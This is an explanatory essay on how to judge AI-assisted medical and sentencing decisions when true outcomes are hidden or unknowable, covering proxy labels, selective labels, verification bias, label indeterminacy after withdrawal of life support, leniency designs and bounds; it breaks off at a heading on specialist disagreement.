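# Judging AI-assisted decisions when no one can know the right answer: medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing

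## What it takes to know whether a decision was right

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives a recommendation, score or suggested answer, called AI advice, to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may use software that estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or proposes a drug, and a judge may see a computed score for a defendant's risk of committing another offence. The doctor or judge can follow the advice or override it. To judge afterwards which was better, someone has to find out the right answer, which is often hard and sometimes impossible in medicine and sentencing.

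An AI-assisted decision comes before its outcome, which may never come. For a patient with a fever, the AI system first computes its advice from the data it has on that patient. The doctor then decides, usually knowing some things that the data leave out. *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (Howard, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, tested in a simulation. When a doctor sends a urine sample to the laboratory, the algorithm ranks 13 antibiotics for that patient. The laboratory has not yet grown anything from the sample, so the ranking and the prescription both come before the result that could show whether the drug suited the bacteria.

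In a simpler version, the advice is either to give antibiotics or to withhold them, and one of the two is right. That leaves four combinations.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed it | Right decision | Wrong decision |
| The doctor overrode it | Wrong decision | Right decision |

A doctor always knows which row a decision belongs in, but the column depends on a fact about the patient that the doctor may never learn. With 13 antibiotics to choose from, even the bottom right-hand cell doesn't guarantee a right decision, because a doctor who rejects one unsuitable drug can pick another unsuitable one. "Right" here means only that the decision fits the facts, so a doctor who reasons well from the available evidence can still be wrong, and a careless one can be right by luck.

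### Ground truth and its stand-ins

Ground truth is the fact that would show a judgement to be right or wrong, such as whether a patient has an infection. AI developers also use the term more loosely. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* defines it both as information that objective evidence shows to be true and, in AI, as the training data that developers treat as the "correct" answers. Three more terms help to keep these senses apart. A reference standard is the best available method of establishing a diagnosis, which researchers use as the answer key although it can be wrong. A label is the recorded answer for one case, which developers use to train or score an AI system. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know, as rearrest does for reoffending.

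Doctors can later check a diagnosis of urinary infection, usually with a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the patient's urine. A culture takes a day or more, and emergency doctors cannot wait that long. Taylor, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting urinary tract infections in the emergency department with machine learning*, gathered records of 80,387 emergency visits by adults who had symptoms and a culture result. They trained several models to predict the culture result from what the hospital had on record before the patient left the department. The best model agreed with the culture in 87.5% of the visits set aside for testing.

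They also graded the doctors, none of whom had seen the model's output. A doctor counted as having diagnosed an infection if the record showed that diagnosis or antibiotics with no clear alternative reason. By this measure, doctors had diagnosed an infection in 5,434 of the 12,313 visits where the culture came back negative, and had missed one in 923 of the 3,524 where it came back positive. The measure is rough, and some of those prescriptions may have been sensible precautions for a sick patient. Still, every decision could be checked against a culture result two days later.

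Even this mark can be wrong, because a urine culture does not diagnose an infection on its own. As *Evaluation of the BD urine culture application* points out, many people carry bacteria in their urine without symptoms and need no treatment. The culture is therefore a reference standard for the ground truth, which is the infection. Taylor and colleagues brought the two closer by including only visits with symptoms. Wasfy, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Machine‐learning prediction of urine‐culture positivity in a multicentre test‐ordered cohort*, did not require symptoms. Of their 2,530 records from three Egyptian teaching hospitals, 552 listed "routine check-up" as the complaint. A record was labelled positive if the laboratory had filed it under positive growth. Their models, the best of which were right about 83% of the time, therefore predicted how the laboratory would file a sample.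 Wasfy and colleagues note that this is not the same as predicting an infection.

The gap can make a model's score too high or too low. *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing clinical AI models, lists imperfect tests, incomplete follow-up and disagreement between raters among the reasons medical labels are uncertain. If doctors have tended to miss a disease in some group of patients, a model that detects it there will look inaccurate, while one that repeats the doctors' omissions will look good.

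### Four ways the truth goes missing

Often nobody checks whether a diagnosis was right. For healthy premenopausal women with typical symptoms of a urinary tract infection, guidelines do not recommend a urine culture before a first course of antibiotics, as Keintz, Alexander and colleagues (2025) note in *Utility of urine culture in men with uncomplicated cystitis in ambulatory settings*. Even among women whose infections keep returning, *Analysis of recurrent urinary tract infection management in women* found a culture for only 52% of visits, and for 23% of telephone visits. A woman who feels better after antibiotics may have had an infection, or something that would have cleared up anyway. There may be good reasons not to test her, but no one will know whether the prescription was right. A model's accuracy among patients who had a culture may not carry over to patients like her, because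 doctors order cultures more readily when a case is severe or unusual.

In other cases, the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the answer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands a cash deposit first. The judge wants to know whether the person would commit a crime or miss court if released without the deposit. Once the judge has demanded cash, nobody can observe that outcome. It is now counterfactual, meaning it is what would have happened under the other decision. Statisticians use the term selective labels for situations where the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome that would test it. A severe form occurs in medicine when doctors withdraw life support, because no one can then see whether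 the patient would have recovered.

Sometimes experts still disagree after everyone has looked, and no better test exists to settle the matter. Doctors used to have an accepted way to confirm endometriosis, in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A surgeon looked inside the abdomen and a laboratory examined the tissue. Recent guidelines from international societies no longer name surgery as the gold standard. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The problem with the 'truth'* why it is hard to name a replacement. Scans often miss superficial disease, surgeons overlook lesions that are clear or lie buried under scar tissue, and a tissue sample may be too small or too damaged to read. If a radiologist reports disease and a surgeon finds none, no further test can establish who is right.

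Finally, there may be no single correct answer to find. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges that together carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years. The judge, who had a report from the risk-scoring program COMPAS rating Loomis a high risk, ruled out probation and imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, part of each under supervision outside prison. Nothing Loomis did later could show whether eleven years was the correct total, rather than nine or thirteen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) observes that sentencing has several purposes, only some of them to do with preventing further crime. On appeal, the court asked whether the judge had explained the reasoning and relied on proper facts and law. Later events might bear out a risk score, because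 it is a prediction, but they can't do the same for a sentence recommended by an AI system, such as the one used in Malaysian courts.

Medicine has this last difficulty too. The algorithm from Howard and colleagues weighs the chance that a drug will work against side effects, cost and the convenience of tablets, using weights from 49 British clinicians. Nitrofurantoin had the highest typical value across the patients in the simulation with the weights of most specialties, but gentamicin did with those of the intensive-care doctors or the surgeons. The patients and predicted probabilities were the same, so the results differed because the specialists wanted different things from a drug.

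### What a proxy leaves out

Developers need labels to train an AI system even when the truth is unavailable, so they use what is in the records. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early causal account of how such labels fall short of what decision-makers care about. For example, a model learns to predict the cost of care instead of the medical need a doctor cares about, or rearrest instead of the reoffending a judge cares about. The paper's diagram has arrows from a person's circumstances to the decision, from the decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to the database entry. Guerdan and colleagues identify five places along those arrows where a systematic gap can open.

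The simplest problem with recorded outcomes is measurement error, as when a person who offends and escapes arrest is counted as a success. The earlier decision can also change the outcome. A patient who recovered because of treatment looks low-risk in the records, and a model that ignores the treatment will underestimate the risk to similar patients who go untreated. Other outcomes are missing because of the decision, a problem called selective labels. A person whom the judge kept in jail, for example, had no chance to miss a court date. Selection bias makes this worse, because past judges released some kinds of people more readily than others, and the recorded outcomes over-represent those people. Confounding occurs when something missing from the database, such as a test result that the doctor read at the bedside, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

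Measurement error can affect any label. The other four problems arise only where the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone sees it. The urine culture is a convenient example partly because a prescription cannot change what was in a sample taken before treatment starts.

A poor proxy is hard to detect because developers usually test a model on cases kept out of its training, and those cases carry the same proxy labels. A high score therefore shows only that the model predicts the proxy. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment from earlier work on child-welfare screening, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and lists the worries that remain. A judge with a perfect forecast of rearrest would still not know who had offended without being caught, or how much weight to give the defendant's liberty.

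Most research on how people use AI advice had overlooked these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that in 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the thing that mattered, gave the person and the AI system the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. In one of the 66, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture. That task has a correct answer and is a fair way to study attention or trust, but it is much less clear that the results apply to a courtroom.

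### Three questions about AI advice

In public debate about AI in medicine and the courts, people tend to confuse three separate questions: whether an AI system is accurate on average, whether people decide better with its advice, and whether a particular decision was right.

Average accuracy is the easiest to measure, if there are trustworthy labels for a suitable sample of cases. The result depends on that sample and those labels as much as on the system. Researchers writing in MIT Sloan Management Review spent 11 months watching managers at a leading health care organisation try out five AI tools. All five had impressive reported results, but several did extremely poorly in the organisation's own pilots.

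An accurate system may still fail to improve anyone's decisions. If a system gives the right advice in 90 of 100 cases, on a question with two possible answers, a doctor who overrides it ten times could get all 100 cases right by correcting its ten errors, or only 80 right by rejecting good advice each time. Doctors sometimes have information that a model lacks. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance (2019)* found that among patients with the same predicted risk of a bacterial urinary infection, those to whom doctors gave antibiotics before the test result were more likely to have one. Finding out whether people decide better with AI advice therefore requires a separate study. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran one in Dane County, where a judge saw a computed bail recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in somewhat more than 30% of cases when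 the judge hadn't seen it, and agreed with it slightly more often when the judge had. The misclassification rate, the share of cases in which the decision did not match the outcome the judge was trying to anticipate, stayed the same.

Suppose a study of this kind had found that doctors were right in 85 cases out of 100 on their own and in 90 with AI advice. The net gain of five may mean that the advice corrected five wrong decisions and caused no new errors, or that it corrected twelve and caused seven. A patient who took part could not tell from the result whether the advice had helped, harmed or made no difference in their own case.

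Suppose a doctor is using the earlier system, which is right in 90 cases of 100, to decide on one patient, and nobody knows which 90 cases it gets right. If nothing sets this patient apart from the rest, the doctor has a good reason to follow the advice, since it is right nine times in ten. If the doctor learns nothing more about the patient, the chance that the advice was right is still nine in ten a year later. The advice was either right or wrong for this patient, but the doctor can't tell which from the system's average accuracy.

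On the 633 records that Wasfy and colleagues used for testing, their leading model made 527 correct predictions and 106 wrong ones, an accuracy of 83%. It was right 77% of the time when it predicted a positive culture and 85% of the time when it predicted a negative one. Those two rates are more useful to a doctor than the overall figure. Dividing the predictions further, by age or by the probability the model attached to each one, would give success rates for smaller groups, but the culture results would still be needed to identify which 106 predictions were wrong.

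Lawyers call this the "group-to-individual" problem, and Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017) applies the term to the Loomis case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court warned trial judges that COMPAS scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual. Judges can still use the scores, just as insurers set premiums and doctors prescribe using group figures, because there is often nothing better before a decision. The court therefore allowed the score as one consideration among several and let the sentence stand. Once Loomis was in prison, no one could find out whether he would have reoffended on probation.

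## Outcomes that the decision itself hides

At a bail hearing, a judge releases a defendant or detains them until trial. Statisticians define two outcomes for the same person. Y(1) is what happens if the judge releases the defendant, and Y(0) is what happens if the judge detains them. Each equals 1 if the defendant misses a court date or the police arrest them for a new offence before trial, and 0 otherwise. The decision, D, equals 1 for release and 0 for detention. The court's records contain only Y(D), the outcome that followed the judge's decision. The other is the counterfactual outcome.

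Detention prevents both kinds of failure, so Y(0) is 0 for everyone and only Y(1) is uncertain. The selective labels problem is that Y(1) is recorded only when D = 1. The missing outcomes would do little harm if judges detained people at random, because the people they released would be a fair sample of all defendants. But judges choose whom to detain, partly for reasons that are never recorded in a database.

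In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. D'Amour wanted to know whether an AI system would have made better decisions than the company's loan officers. When an officer had approved someone the system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But applicants whom the officers had refused had no repayment record, so D'Amour could not check whether the system would have been right to lend to them.

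Likewise, a court can test AI advice about a defendant only if the judge releases that person. Judges therefore learn only about mistaken releases, such as when a released defendant commits a robbery. They never find out which detained defendants would have attended every hearing.

### Verification bias

Doctors hide outcomes in a similar way when they choose whom to test. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo point out in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) that a hospital may have routine measurements for all its patients but a final diagnosis only for those it sent for a definitive test. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. It is worst when the advice being evaluated also influences who gets the test.

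Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI system flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so it detects 80% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. Doctors then send nine in ten of the flagged patients for the definitive test, but only one in ten of the others. They therefore test 72 sick and 81 healthy patients whom the system flagged, and 2 sick and 81 healthy patients whom it did not. A researcher with only these 236 results would overestimate the share of sick patients the system detects, at 97% (72 of 74), and underestimate the share of healthy patients it clears, at 50% (81 of 162).

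In this example, a researcher can correct for the missing test results. Each unflagged patient who was tested represents ten unflagged patients, so the 2 who were sick represent 20. Similarly, the 72 sick patients who were flagged and tested represent 80. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It works here because the doctors chose whom to test based on the flag and otherwise at random. If they had also favored unflagged patients who looked more ill, the 2 sick patients would no longer represent 20, and the correction would give a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

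Verification bias is still the milder form of the problem. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test could often show which, although it may also find disease that would never have caused harm. No later test can show how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, because the release did not happen.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

The most thoroughly studied example of an outcome that can never be observed comes from intensive care. Every year more than 150,000 Americans enter hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, many of them in a coma. Doctors must judge who might wake up. When they see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The unobserved outcome, Y(1), is whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

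Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one hospital. Half of those who woke up took more than 47 hours, and a quarter took more than 91. Among patients whose doctors expected a poor neurological outcome, a quarter of the withdrawals of life support came within 37 hours. The two groups differed in many ways, but doctors clearly withdrew life support from some patients at a stage when others who later woke were still comatose.

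The researchers asked 38 specialists from several countries to review all 1,431 patients who had died without it becoming clear whether they would have recovered. Most had died after treatment was withdrawn, and the rest of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and electrical recordings and asked a presenter questions. Each then privately estimated how likely the patient would have been to regain consciousness and leave hospital alive if treatment had continued. All the specialists reviewing a patient put the chance below 1% in 518 cases, while at least one put it at 1% or more in the other 913 (64%).

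To check the specialists' judgment, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes. The lowest estimate for any of them was a 25 to 50% chance of recovery. This is good evidence that the specialists can recognise patients who will recover. It is much weaker evidence about the 1,431, because the specialists had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life-sustaining treatment prevents doctors from learning whether a patient would have recovered, and they knew that those 1,431 patients had died.

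In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied how such gaps affect an AI system that predicts recovery. Of the 2,676 patients in their records, 1,026 had a known outcome and the other 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support. A developer must decide how to handle those 1,650 before training a model, even if that only means leaving them out. Schoeffer and colleagues built ten models, each treating the missing labels differently, and set out the assumptions that must hold for each treatment to be sound.

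| What the developer does with the missing labels | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Leaves these patients out | They resemble the patients with known outcomes |
| Leaves them out, but gives more weight to known patients who resemble them | Doctors sometimes continue treatment for every kind of patient, and nothing outside the records affects the choice |
| Counts them all as unable to recover | Every withdrawal was correct |
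| Copies the outcome of the most similar known patient | A similar enough patient exists, and the developer knows how to measure similarity |
| Trains on each of three specialists' estimates separately | All estimates deserve equal weight, even contradictory ones |
| Averages the three estimates | An average of different views of a case means something |
| Takes the most optimistic estimate | The optimist is right |
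| Uses the estimates only where all three fall on the same side of 1% | Specialists who agree are right, and the disputed cases carry no useful information |
| Uses them only where all three are at or below 1% | Specialists who agree that there is no hope are right |
| Does the same, and also reweights the known patients | As above, together with the conditions for reweighting |

Some of these conditions are false. Patients whose treatment stopped differ from the others, and doctors listen to relatives, whose words the data don't record. Other conditions cannot be checked. Schoeffer and colleagues coined the term label indeterminacy for cases where some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in. The problem goes beyond missing data, because no further inquiry could establish whether a particular patient would have woken, and the available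 statistical methods for working around that all rest on assumptions like those in the table.

The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.93. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above a randomly chosen patient who did not. But for 323 of the 1,650 patients with missing labels (19.6%), one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less and another put it above 10%. Clinicians often use 1% as the threshold when they discuss whether to continue life support, so the two forecasts could lead to opposite decisions.

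Copying the most similar patient caused many of these conflicts, but more familiar methods also conflict. Medical researchers very often count every withdrawal as a death that would have happened anyway. Another common method is to leave those patients out. For 111 patients, the first method's model predicted 1% or less and the second's predicted more than 10%. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain this, since the two models that left those patients out, one with reweighting and one without, had no such conflicts.

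Which model was more optimistic also depended on the patient. The model trained on the most optimistic specialist gave one patient a chance of a good outcome above 70%, while the model that copied similar patients put it below 5%. For a second patient, the model that copied similar patients gave the higher chance. A hospital that decided to err on the side of hope would therefore not know which model to buy.

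The usual test could not have revealed any of this, because it uses only patients with known outcomes, and all ten methods give those patients the same labels. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend also comparing the models' predictions for patients whose outcomes are unknown, and telling users how the developer filled in the missing labels. They also recommend that developers build models to predict something with a known answer, such as how experts judged similar cases in the past.

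### Scoring the known and unknown cases separately

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) turned the comparison into a scoring system. It covered 2,497 patients from the same line of research. The outcome was known in 1,068 "certain" cases, and 726 of these patients had recovered. In the other 1,429 cases, labelled "uncertain", 867 patients had died after a withdrawal, and 562 had suffered organ failure or another arrest before anyone could see whether they would wake.

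Shen and colleagues score each model separately on the certain and uncertain cases. For the certain cases, they compute the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. For the uncertain cases, they measure how far the prediction is, on average, from the mean of the specialists' estimates. They also built a neural network with two adjustable settings. One gives more weight to patients known to have done poorly, and the other moves the network's predictions for uncertain patients closer to the specialists' estimates.

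| Version of the network | AUC, certain cases (higher is better) | Brier score, certain cases (lower is better) | Average gap from specialists, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on certain cases alone | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pull towards specialists | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pull towards specialists | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC hardly moves, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, but the probabilities change a lot. The network trained only on cases that were certain typically differed from the specialists by 41 percentage points on an uncertain patient, and it gave many of these patients chances of recovery like those of people who had woken up. With the strongest pull, the gap shrank to 5 points, but the network also gave very low chances to patients who had recovered.

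Agreement with the specialists came with a large loss of accuracy. Predicting 68% for each of the certain patients, the share of them who recovered, would give a Brier score of about 0.22, and both of the adjusted networks in the table did worse than that. The small gap from the specialists is also less impressive than it looks. Most of the specialists' estimates were close to zero, so a model can come near them by predicting almost no chance of recovery for everybody. Shen and colleagues found that this partly explained the strongest setting's results, since it lowered the predictions even for patients for whom every specialist had seen some hope.

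Part of the conflict may come from how little information the network had. It was given nine clinical facts about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, while the specialists had also seen scans and brain recordings. If a patient who recovered and a patient whom the specialists thought hopeless have the same nine facts, the network must give them the same probability, so it cannot match both the first patient's recovery and the specialists' view of the second. Richer data might ease this trade-off but would not show whether the specialists were right, and Shen and colleagues are careful to treat the specialists' estimates as beliefs, not outcomes.

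### Self-fulfilling prophecies

A hidden outcome leaves a gap in the records, but after a withdrawal of life support there may seem to be no gap, because the death seems to show that the patient could not have recovered. A doctor sees a sign that suggests a poor outlook, the family agrees to stop treatment, and the patient dies. The next doctor who looks up patients with that sign finds that nearly all of them died. Elmer and colleagues describe how this cycle can sustain a mistaken belief among clinicians and researchers, since each death appears to confirm the judgement that led to it.

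AI advice can enter the same cycle, and a system can then appear most accurate where it does the most harm. Suppose 20 of 100 comatose patients would wake up with continued treatment, and an AI system predicts that all 100 will die. If doctors ignore the system and continue treatment, 80 patients die and its accuracy is 80%. If they follow it and withdraw treatment from half the patients, chosen at random, all 50 of those die along with about 40 of the rest, and its accuracy rises to about 90%. If they withdraw treatment from everyone, all 100 die, including the 20 who would have woken up, and the same predictions are 100% accurate.

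Shen and colleagues note that if a developer labels every patient whose treatment was withdrawn as having failed to recover, the resulting model largely predicts when doctors stopped treatment. Bail records pose a different problem, because they contain no outcomes for the kinds of people whom judges always detain.

Valdrighi and colleagues use an imaginary lender to show how badly this can go. Nine in ten of its applicants belong to one group and the rest to another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, which can be zero or positive. A positive weight raises the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero. But once the weight is even slightly positive, the lender accepts only the small group, sees all of them repay, and retrains the model on those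 results. The weight then jumps to the highest value the model permits. The model now gives nine-tenths of applicants the lowest chance of repayment it can, although the lender has never lent to any of them. The example is deliberately extreme, and it shows that a model can have a perfect record among accepted cases while being as wrong as possible about everybody else.

Intensive-care researchers have tried to break the cycle by delaying withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment and standardising the assessment that precedes it, but Elmer and colleagues report that early withdrawal remains common despite recommendations against it. Others have studied places where law or custom rules out withdrawal, but doctors there may still treat a patient less aggressively if they expect the patient to die. Not every withdrawal reflects a forecasting error, since families may reasonably decline further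 treatment even when recovery is possible, for instance because of the condition the patient would be left in.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

No one can see what a detained defendant would have done if released, but another judge might have released that defendant. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge receives, on average, the same mix of defendants. A lenient judge's records then contain information about how the kind of defendant a strict judge detains behaves after release.

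Suppose that a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and that 7 of the 70 go on to miss court or face a new arrest. A lenient judge in the same court releases 90 of every 100, and on average 12.6 of them fail in this way. The lenient judge has released 20 more people per 100 and seen 5.6 more failures. The failure rate among the extra 20 is therefore

(12.6 − 7) ÷ (90 − 70) = 5.6 ÷ 20 = 28%.

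Only 10% of the people the strict judge released failed. Anyone who assumed that the detained would fail at the same rate would have underestimated the rate for these 20 by a factor of nearly three.

Economists call this a leniency design, and the manual *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains the idea behind it. Cases must be assigned at random, and the assignment must affect outcomes only through the decision under study. The second condition fails if, for example, the lenient judge also sends more text-message reminders of court dates, because the reminders would then cause some of the difference in failures. Reading the 28% as the failure rate of 20 particular people per 100 also requires assuming that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

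Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, explain why that last assumption is doubtful. It requires judges to rank defendants in the same order of risk and to differ only in how much risk they accept. But judges also differ in skill and in which crimes worry them most. Statistical tests often reject the assumption, as does evidence from courts where several judges rule on the same case.

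Even a small disagreement about whom to release makes this calculation unreliable. For example, the lenient judge might detain 5 of the 70 people the strict judge would release, and release 25 whom the strict judge would detain. The 5.6 additional failures are then the failures among the 25 minus those among the 5. The failure rate among the 25 is 22% if none of the 5 would have failed and 42% if all of them would have, and the records are identical in both cases.

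Kolesár and colleagues apply the method to almost 600,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which courts assigned judges more or less at random. Judges released about 70% of black defendants and 77% of white defendants. Of those released, 32.9% of black defendants and 26.9% of white defendants missed court or were arrested again. The rate is much higher among the additional people whom more lenient judges release, at an estimated 49.7% for black defendants and 48.1% for white defendants, based on a line fitted through the results of all the judges, from strictest to most lenient. This suggests that judges do detain riskier people than they release, but also that about half of these borderline defendants would attend court and have no new arrest if released.

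Like a system's average accuracy, the 28% in the example is a rate and does not show what any one person would have done. Among the 30 people in every 100 whom the strict judge detained, there should be 20 whom the lenient judge would have released, but the two judges saw different defendants, so the records do not show which people these are. The records also do not show which of the 20 are the 28% who would have failed. The method gives no estimate for the remaining 10, whom both judges would detain.

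The idea of using differences between judges to test algorithms goes back to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the problem in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. They proposed comparing decision-makers by two observable figures, the share of people released and the share of all cases that end in a failure after release. The same five researchers returned to the subject in their 2018 paper *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, with Kleinberg as first author.

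Researchers can also use the lenient judge's cases to compare an algorithm with the strict judge. The algorithm picks 20 people to detain from the 90 whom the lenient judge released, all of whose outcomes are known. If fewer than 7 of the remaining 70 failed, the algorithm and the lenient judge together did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This test does not require the judges to agree on who is dangerous. But the algorithm cannot release anyone whom the lenient judge detained, so the test cannot show what would happen if the algorithm made all the decisions.

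### Bounds on what nobody observed

When no comparison can recover an outcome, statisticians can still calculate the best and worst it could be. Suppose a city wants to know how many defendants would fail if judges released everybody. Based on the strict judge's records, at least 7 per 100 would fail if all 30 detained people would behave, and at most 37 if none would. The lenient judge detained only 10, so the range from those records is 12.6 to 22.6. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, both ranges must contain the true figure, and here the lenient judge's range lies entirely inside the strict judge's.

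Kolesár and colleagues show how to compute such bounds with many judges. For a policy of releasing everyone, assuming that judges rank defendants alike does not narrow the bounds, so researchers can drop this doubtful assumption. In New York, the bounds were tight enough to suggest that the additional people released under such a policy would have higher misconduct rates than the people judges already release.

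A less drastic policy is harder to assess. If the city ordered the strictest 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%, those judges might comply by releasing people whom no judge has released before. In that case, past records could not be used to estimate the result. To get a useful range, Kolesár and colleagues had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, which they took from courts where panels of judges hear the same cases.

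Bounds can be too wide to help a doctor advise a family. In the cardiac arrest data, Elmer and colleagues calculate that between 26% and 86% of patients might have had a good outcome with continued treatment, depending on the assumptions made about the 1,431 uncertain cases.

For AI advice, the width depends on how many defendants the judge detained but the AI system would have released. Suppose a judge detained 30 of 100 defendants and the system would have released 12 of those 30. For each of the 12, either the judge or the system was right, and no one knows which, so these cases could shift the comparison by up to 12 errors in either direction. The 18 whom both would detain do not affect the comparison, because the judge and the system are either both right or both wrong about them. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues used both arms of their bail trial to make the uncertain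 group smaller.

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that hidden cases are not too different from visible ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how much the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) can differ between the two groups. Suppose half of the observed people with certain recorded characteristics fail. If the odds for hidden people with the same characteristics differ by at most a factor of two, between a third and two-thirds of the hidden people would fail. The factor has to come from outside the data, and a plausible choice can be wrong.

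The two judges from the earlier example show how. Suppose nothing in the records distinguishes the defendants. The strict judge released people who failed 10% of the time, so a factor of two would allow a failure rate of at most 18.2% among the 30 detained. But the lenient judge's records imply at least 5.6 failures among those 30, or 18.7%, even if none of the 10 people whom both judges detained would have failed. Someone who had only the strict judge's cases could not discover the mistake.

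More records of the same kind would not help. Mansouri describes a population in which a quarter of the outcomes are visible, and half of those visible outcomes are failures. One model predicts failure for everybody and another for nobody. Each is right in half of the visible cases, however many there are. But if none of the people with hidden outcomes would fail, the second model is right for 87.5% of the whole population and the first for 12.5%. If all of them would fail, the figures are reversed.

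Sometimes the available evidence is enough to settle a choice even though some outcomes are hidden. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that an accuracy figure based on visible outcomes may be too high, which could lead a regulator to approve the wrong system. They then identify conditions under which the data show that an existing algorithm does not strike the best available balance between accuracy and fairness. In those cases, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are. The result is mathematical so far, and they are still developing applications.

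Finding some of the missing outcomes is the surest way to narrow the range. Mansouri tested this on loans whose repayment was known, by hiding some of the outcomes and then revealing a few of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen where they would matter most, typically removed 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, compared with 16% when the same share was chosen at random. A hospital could do something similar by giving the definitive test to a few patients whom doctors would normally not test. A court could learn about future defendants by releasing some whom it would otherwise detain, at some risk to the public, but it could not learn what those already detained would have done. Nor could a hospital learn whether a patient who died after doctors withdrew life support would otherwise have survived.

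## Diagnoses that no further test can settle

Any number of pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, can study the same skin biopsy slide for as long as they like and still disagree about whether it shows cancer. There may be no other test that can settle who is right. Anyone who wants to score an AI system on such slides must first decide whose diagnosis to treat as correct.

### Where the answer key comes from

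Tissue is the usual reference standard for cancer. A doctor takes a sample, a laboratory slices and stains it, and a pathologist reads it under a microscope. The sample can miss the tumour, or the pathologist can misread it. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a quality check in which pathologists reviewed 4,950 breast biopsies before surgery and found discrepancies in 403, about 8%.

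A doctor can also wait and see what happens. A shadow on a scan that hasn't grown in two years was probably not cancer. But this can take years, some patients never come back, and a disease that appears after two years may not have been there at the first visit. If the patient is treated in the meantime, no one can observe what would have happened without treatment.

Many scans can be checked only against what experts saw in them. Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, explain that a proper gold standard for cancer is expensive because it requires long follow-up, molecular tests and patients' outcomes. So developers often use the opinion of experienced clinicians instead and call it ground truth.

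Experts can disagree about whether a patient has a disease because it is hard to see, even when it is definitely either present or absent. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a faint line on an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, but a CT scan would usually settle the question. Endometriosis can be harder to settle, because even keyhole surgery with a biopsy, long the reference standard for confirming it, can miss lesions, so a negative result may leave the question open.

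They can also disagree when a disease is one part of a continuous range, because people have to choose where it starts. Moles, for example, range from plainly harmless to plainly malignant. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes a scheme that divides this range into five classes, and notes that pathologists are most likely to agree at the two ends. In the middle, two pathologists can see the same cells and disagree only about where melanoma begins. A sharper microscope would not settle the disagreement, because that boundary is a convention. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, also has a conventional boundary. An international task force changed the criteria in 2016, so the same patient could have sepsis under the old definition but not the new one.

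Some conventions are more useful than others, and doctors have good reasons for where they draw these lines. There is also a fact about how a borderline mole would develop if nobody removed it, but the pathologist has only a slide, which shows the mole as it was when it was removed.

### How often specialists disagree

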